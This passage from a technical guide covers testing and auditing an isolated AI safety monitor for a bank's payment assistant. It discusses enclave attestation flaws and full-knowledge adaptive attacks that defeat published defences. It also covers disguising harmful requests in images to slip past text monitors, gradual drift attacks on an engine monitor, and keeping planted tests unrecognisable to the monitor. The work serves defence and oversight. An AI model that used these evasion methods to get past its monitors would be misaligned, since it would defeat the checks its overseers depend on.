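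All these proofs also require trust in the company behind the enclave. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon runs the machines and signs the attestations, so a user who distrusts Amazon gains little. For NVIDIA's GPUs, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the design is proprietary and that outside researchers have little documentation. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for this trust by proving mathematically that a program produced a result, without revealing the program's secrets. But Bicakci judges that such proofs take far too much computation for large language models. They may be practical sooner for a very small classifier.

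Enclaves can also have flaws. In April 2026, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) disclosed a fault in the firmware of some server processors that could let an administrator interfere with a program in an enclave. AMD issued updates for its main server chips and listed the minimum version number that an attestation should show. An outsider who checks the monitor's hash but not this version number could accept a proof from a machine without the fix.

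Researchers also published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, which SecurityWeek reported could undermine GPU attestation as well. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat such attacks as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Outsiders want protection against the bank, but if the enclave is in the bank's building, the bank has the physical access these attacks require. Proofs from a rented machine in a cloud provider's data centre would be more convincing, because a dishonest bank would also need help from someone at the provider.

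The bank could go further by running the monitor on enclaves from two companies and requiring matching proofs from both. A forger would then have to break both enclaves to produce a false pair of proofs, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a thief who wanted the weights would need to break only one.

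## Measuring whether an isolated monitor works

A valid proof shows the regulator that the bank's monitor checked a payment, but a monitor can check every payment and still miss most thieves. The bank has to test how much the monitor misses, and isolation makes that harder. Outside researchers, who find many flaws in ordinary software, cannot query the monitor. Once the monitor is in use, privacy rules may stop even the bank's own staff from reading the payments it judges. The bank should start testing before release, when it can still give testers everything they ask for.

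### Does hiding the design help?

Many security engineers go further than Kerckhoffs's principle and argue that hiding a design makes a system weaker, because honest researchers are less likely to find its flaws. Others argue that a published design shows attackers how to approach the system, so hiding the details makes attacks take more effort.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modelled the dispute as a game. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more by doing so. Each hacker chooses a system to examine. Open systems cost nothing to examine and closed ones cost something. If several hackers choose the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

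w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)],

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a function that rises with skill. Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every stable pattern in which no hacker would gain by switching.

The result depends on the cost of examining a closed system. Suppose that studying the bank's hidden monitor takes €5,000 worth of time, and that a flaw is worth €1,000 to an honest researcher and €50,000 to a thief. The researcher would lose money even if certain to find a flaw, but a thief with a one in five chance of finding one would expect a profit of €5,000, so secrecy would discourage only the researcher.

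This proof is about a simplified model, and Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question. They call the idea that publishing a design helps attackers "not wrong", and argue only that the benefits of openness are larger.

The argument may be weaker for a learned monitor, because in the model a flaw counts as safely found once a good hacker reports it. Engineers can often fix a reported flaw in ordinary code with a small change, but if someone reports a harmful payment that the bank's classifier allows, they may have to retrain the classifier, and similar payments may still get through. The bank could also get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights, by paying for reports and promising not to sue researchers, as the owner does in Park and Park's idea of an open system.

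### Testing with and without the design

The bank can measure how much its own monitor depends on secrecy without settling the general dispute. It needs an outsider test, in which the attackers know only what a customer could know, and a full-knowledge test, in which the bank tells them the monitor's design, thresholds and rules.

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed in the outsider test and 60% in the full-knowledge test. Then the monitor by itself stops only 40% of attacks. Secrecy stops another 55%, and the bank could lose that protection as soon as a former employee reveals how the monitor works.

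The outsider test can easily make secrecy look more effective than it is. Real outsiders can open accounts, watch which payments fail, and try again for months. If the testers get one afternoon and no feedback, the result reflects those limits as well as their lack of knowledge.

Many published evaluations have skipped the full-knowledge test, in which the attacker knows the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which examines language models that grade other models' answers, leaves this test to future work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero.

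Full-knowledge testers need a copy of the monitor, which creates a new way for it to leak. The bank should run that copy on a machine with no network connection and delete it after testing. It should also protect the testers' report as carefully as the monitor's weights, since the report lists attacks that work.

### The engine monitor under both tests

Arunkumar and colleagues built an engine monitor that shows how different the two results can be. It relies on the physical rule that a machine's remaining life cannot increase, and can drop by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. The researchers tested it on 10,196 windows of sensor readings, each 30 cycles long, from 100 simulated jet engines.

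The full-knowledge attacker knew the range of physically possible values, the alarm thresholds, the margin around each prediction, and the policy that turns a prediction into a maintenance decision. In one attack, it tried to make a healthy engine look close to failure without setting off the monitor, so that the agent would order needless work. Against a simpler monitor that checked only whether each prediction was physically possible, the attacker could do this in 52.9% of healthy windows. The rule about change over time cut that to 4.6%, and cut the reverse attack, which hides a failing engine, from 15.1% to zero. The monitor escalated 2.7% of windows that nobody had tampered with.

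Most attack tests depend on the testers' ingenuity, so a low success rate may only mean that they missed a stronger attack. This test is more reliable because the researchers could calculate the result exactly, assuming the attacker could shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles. At any moment the monitor accepts a single unbroken range of predictions, so the attacker's best move is to push the prediction to the end of that range.

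The evaluation also compared the monitor with three other defences. Adversarial training trains the prediction model on distorted readings. An uncertainty check rejects a prediction when several versions of the model disagree too much. An outlier detector rejects readings that are statistically far from the training data. The fixed attack was a single distortion designed to mislead the prediction model without taking any monitor into account.

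| Defence | Healthy windows where the fixed attack caused a false alarm | The same, for an attacker who knew the defence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% | 44.8 |
| Uncertainty check | 23.5% | 92.5% | 69.0 |
| Outlier detector | 0.0% | 50.4% | 50.4 |
| Physical rule | 0.6% | 4.6% | 4.0 |

The outlier detector stopped the fixed attack completely, so an engineer who saw only that result would choose it. However, an attacker who knew the detector's threshold could still cause a false alarm in half of the healthy windows. The physical rule remained almost as effective when the attacker knew its details, so its owner could publish the design at little risk.

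The gaps probably overstate the value of secrecy, because the fixed attack did not try to evade anything and an outsider who probed patiently would do better. The researchers also tested the three other defences on only 1,000 healthy windows, but tested the physical rule on all of them.

The physical rule remains effective because it limits how far an attacker can move the prediction without being detected, whereas the outlier detector's score is not tied to the state of the engine in this way. If the past readings allow a prediction to fall by m cycles, and the monitor tolerates a further error of τ, then an undetected attack can lower the prediction by at most m + τ. For example, if the past readings put the lowest plausible remaining life at 100 cycles and τ is 20, the attacker cannot push the prediction below 80 without raising an alarm, however well they know the monitor.

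The 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an untampered history. An attacker who kept up the distortion could lower the prediction a little each time, and each accepted value became part of the history for the next check. This attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy windows. When the history was updated only at inspections by a person, the success rate fell to 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles, but rose slightly to 65.5% with one every 50 cycles. A single-attempt test would have missed this weakness, so the bank should let its testers work against one account for weeks.

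The engine monitor also misses a class of attack. Text planted in a manual can leave the urgency of a repair unchanged but alter the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date. These attacks succeeded 18% of the time without the monitor and 16% with it. Adding a second monitor, which tracks whether each detail came from retrieved text, stopped all of these attacks, but escalated 24% of those requests. The researchers expected the gap and wrote a test for it. The bank should also write tests for anything its monitor does not check, such as the date of a payment.

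Results from simulated engines may not carry over to real ones. On data from a real air compressor in the Porto metro, the physical rule cut the share of healthy windows the attacker could reach from 99.8% to 10.4%. But it escalated 7.5% of the undisturbed windows, above its 5% target, and the data covered only two failures.

### Judging verdicts that nobody may read

After release, the bank needs to know how well the monitor works on real payments, because customers' requests may differ from anything in the tests. Some services promise that no employee will read these requests, so their operators can count the monitor's verdicts but cannot tell which were right.

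Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried using a second model to judge the verdicts. For an item x and a verdict ŷ, the second model estimates

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ),

where y is the correct verdict. It needs no access to the monitor's weights or scores, so it would also work on a rented monitor.

The Microsoft researchers used three downloadable monitors and 13 public datasets that included harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and harmless text. To imitate the move to unfamiliar live traffic, they held back one dataset at a time and built the second model from the other 12. In the best approach, they gave GPT-5.4 instructions and 10 labelled examples, then asked it whether each verdict was correct.

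They compared the second model with a simple alternative, which is to assume that the monitor is always right.

| Monitor | Accuracy of assuming it is always right | Accuracy of the best second model | Gain in points | Gain when the second model saw only fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 25.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 11.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 13.6 | 3.1 |

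The gains varied sharply between datasets. The best second model beat the simple assumption on 11 of the 13 datasets with Granite Guardian, but on only six with Qwen3Guard. An operator cannot know in advance which datasets live traffic will resemble.

The last column covers services that do not let even a machine reread the text. The researchers removed personal information, converted each text into 3,072 numbers, kept only whether each number was positive or negative, and added random noise. The second model learned almost nothing from the resulting data. Using the full values of all 3,072 numbers produced gains of 14.4, 3.0 and 1.2 points, but other researchers have shown that such numbers can reveal much of the original text.

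Faulkner and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of the monitor's overall accuracy. Even in the best case, the second model's stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by about 20 points on average. The scores are more useful for ranking verdicts. About a third of all Qwen3Guard's verdicts were wrong, but with the best ranking, the error rate was 10% among the most trusted 36%. An operator could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a stronger monitor.

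The bank would benefit less, because its monitor is already right about 99.5% of the time. Suppose a second model flags 70% of wrong verdicts but also 10% of correct ones. Of the roughly 995,000 payments that the monitor allows each day, five are harmful. The second model would flag about 3.5 of the five, along with 99,500 harmless payments. Harmful payments would be seven times as common among the flagged payments as among all allowed ones, but they would still make up only about 1 in 28,000 of those flagged.

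A second model also reads text that attackers write, and text that fools the monitor may fool the second model too. The bank should let the second model read the log store and report to staff, but give it no connection that could change a verdict.

Fraud reports are another source of evidence, since a customer who loses money usually complains. If victims reported all five of the day's misses and reviewers confirmed the 95 correct blocks, the bank could calculate the miss rate as 5 in 100. If they reported only three, the bank would calculate 3 in 98, or about 3%, and overestimate how well the monitor works.

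### Planting tests in live traffic

The bank can measure the miss rate more directly by counting how often the monitor catches items that the bank already knows to be harmful. If the true miss rate is β and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − β)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

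β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If the monitor misses nothing in 300 tests, the bank can conclude that the miss rate is probably below 1%. With only 50 tests and no misses, that upper limit rises to 5.8%. To establish the 1% limit separately for each of six kinds of fraud, the bank therefore needs 300 tests of each kind, or 1,800 in total. If the true miss rate is 5%, 300 tests would show about 15 misses, and the bank could conclude only that the rate is roughly between 3% and 8%.

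Only 1 in 10,000 of the bank's ordinary requests is harmful, so finding 300 harmful ones would take about 3 million requests. The bank receives that many in three days, but reviewers would have to check every one, which would take 100,000 hours at two minutes each. The bank therefore has to create its own harmful payments and plant them among the real ones.

Ten planted payments a day would give 300 in a month without noticeably adding to the load. The payment service keeps a private list of them, sends each one to the monitor as usual, records the verdict and discards the payment. An attacker who added a real payment to the list could stop that payment but could not use the list to get a payment approved, so the list does not create a way around the monitor.

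The monitor must not be able to recognise the tests. The test accounts need believable histories, and the planted payments should vary in amount and time. Staff also have to keep these payments out of the training data, or the monitor will learn to recognise them.

The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those tested. A thief will look for a kind of attack the bank did not think of, so planted tests cannot replace the full-knowledge test. Planted tests do show whether the whole live system still works, including the connections and settings that a laboratory test leaves out.

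### Which refusals belong to the monitor

If the bank plants requests in the banking app, the assistant will refuse some of them before they reach the monitor. Suppose it refuses 60%. Only 120 of 300 planted requests then reach the monitor, and catching all 120 limits its miss rate to 2.5%, not the 1% that catching 300 would give. Counting all 300 as successes would treat the assistant's 180 refusals as catches by the monitor.

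*0%, 45%, or 99%* measured how large this error can be. The researchers identified the monitor's blocks by their fixed wording and used another model to count the remaining refusals. They tested one text monitor with two models and two ways of disguising a harmful request, using 100 prompts in each case.

| What the monitor read | Blocked by the monitor | Refused by the model | Monitor's share of refusals |
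|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can occur only in testing. An attacker would never send the plain request alongside the disguised one, but some benchmarks store both side by side, and a tester can easily give the monitor the wrong one. This mistake reduced the measured attack success to 1%, when the real figure was between 25% and 48%. The bank's testers should give the monitor the invoice file itself, never their own description of the fraud in it.

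The share of requests the monitor blocks can also overstate the harm it prevents. When it read the disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, but attack success was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than with no monitor. The model would probably have refused some of those requests anyway. To measure what the monitor adds, the bank has to run the same tests with the monitor switched off.

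Tests on harmless requests are as necessary as tests on harmful ones. When the requests were in images, two text monitors blocked none of the 100 harmful items, the 100 harmless ones that looked suspicious, or the 100 ordinary ones. The monitors failed because the images never reached them, so retraining them or moving their thresholds would not have helped. A monitor that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful items. The opposite error is to reward a monitor for blocking everything. With Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety result also refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

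### Secret tests and tamper-evident records

A good test result is weaker evidence that a monitor works if the engineers have already seen the tests. Suppose they build 20 versions of the monitor, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and try them all on the same 300 harmful payments. If the results are independent, there is an even chance that at least one version will miss eight or fewer. The engineers would choose that version and report a miss rate of 2.7% or lower, although its true rate is still 5%.

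The bank can avoid this with two sets of tests. Engineers use one as often as they like. Someone outside the team keeps the other and runs it once, on the version chosen for release. A regulator's secret tests in an enclave would serve the same purpose. Planted tests appear in the bank's logs, so the bank should retire each one after use.

The records of all this are also a target, since an insider could delete the failures. One protection is a hash chain. Each new record i gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

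hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

As with the public log of versions, anyone who holds an earlier hash can detect a change. If the bank sends its latest hash to the regulator every hour, an insider can secretly rewrite only the last hour's records.

An auditor checking one record in a simple chain may have to recompute a whole day of hashes. A hash tree makes this faster by combining the records' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash is left. With a million records, 20 other hashes are enough to prove that one record belongs to the tree. The bank could therefore show a customer that the verdict on their payment was in that day's log without revealing other customers' verdicts.

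Neither method shows that a record was true when the bank wrote it. The bank could still record "allow" for a payment that the monitor never saw, so the auditor should compare the log with the signed verdicts that attestation makes possible. The bank also has to delete personal data eventually, so it can keep the details outside the chain with a long random number for each record, and put only the hash of the two in the chain. After the bank deletes the details and the number, the chain stays intact and nobody can guess the details from the hash.

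### What auditors need, and what the law requires

An auditor who receives only the bank's own summary cannot check much. A useful audit needs a copy of the monitor for full-knowledge testing, the logs, and the history of who changed which setting. The auditor should also be able to run tests without warning the staff, for example by opening ordinary accounts and attempting fraudulent-looking payments to another account the auditor controls. The payment service would not have these on its list of tests, so a dishonest bank could not treat them differently.

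All this access creates new routes to the monitor. The bank can limit the risk by giving auditors a copy of the log store and an offline copy of the monitor, but no account on the live system.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins for each large developer on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the yearly audits must assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. Auditors need proven expertise in the safety of the most capable models. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state, within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency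 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

The law would not cover the bank's monitor, although it might cover the company that supplies the assistant's model. Even then, the audit would concern much larger dangers than stolen payments, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bank could still copy the law's rules on independence and publication into its contract with an auditor.

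The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how people use a system. Systems it classes as high-risk will have to record events automatically and withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour or outputs. The high-risk uses include credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the bank's monitor. They probably would apply to a monitor inside a high-risk system, such as a system that scores job applicants.

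### Appeals by blocked users

Planted tests and audits do not help a customer whose rent payment the bank has just refused. If the monitor wrongly stops 5,000 payments a day and reviewers release 98% of them, 100 honest customers a day still cannot pay, and only they know that the bank has made a mistake.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and who can verify the customer's identity. That person can see the full record, but the limits on what a refusal may reveal still apply, since thieves will appeal too. If the appeal succeeds, the bank should release that one payment without exempting the payee from later checks. Otherwise, a thief could win an appeal over a small, harmless payment and then send a large one to the same account.

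Successful appeals also give the bank examples of false blocks that its reviewers missed. These examples are not a fair sample, because a company that cannot pay its staff will complain within the hour, while someone with little confidence or poor English may give up. The bank can check for this bias by planting harmless payments that resemble those of different customer groups and comparing how often the monitor blocks each group's payments.
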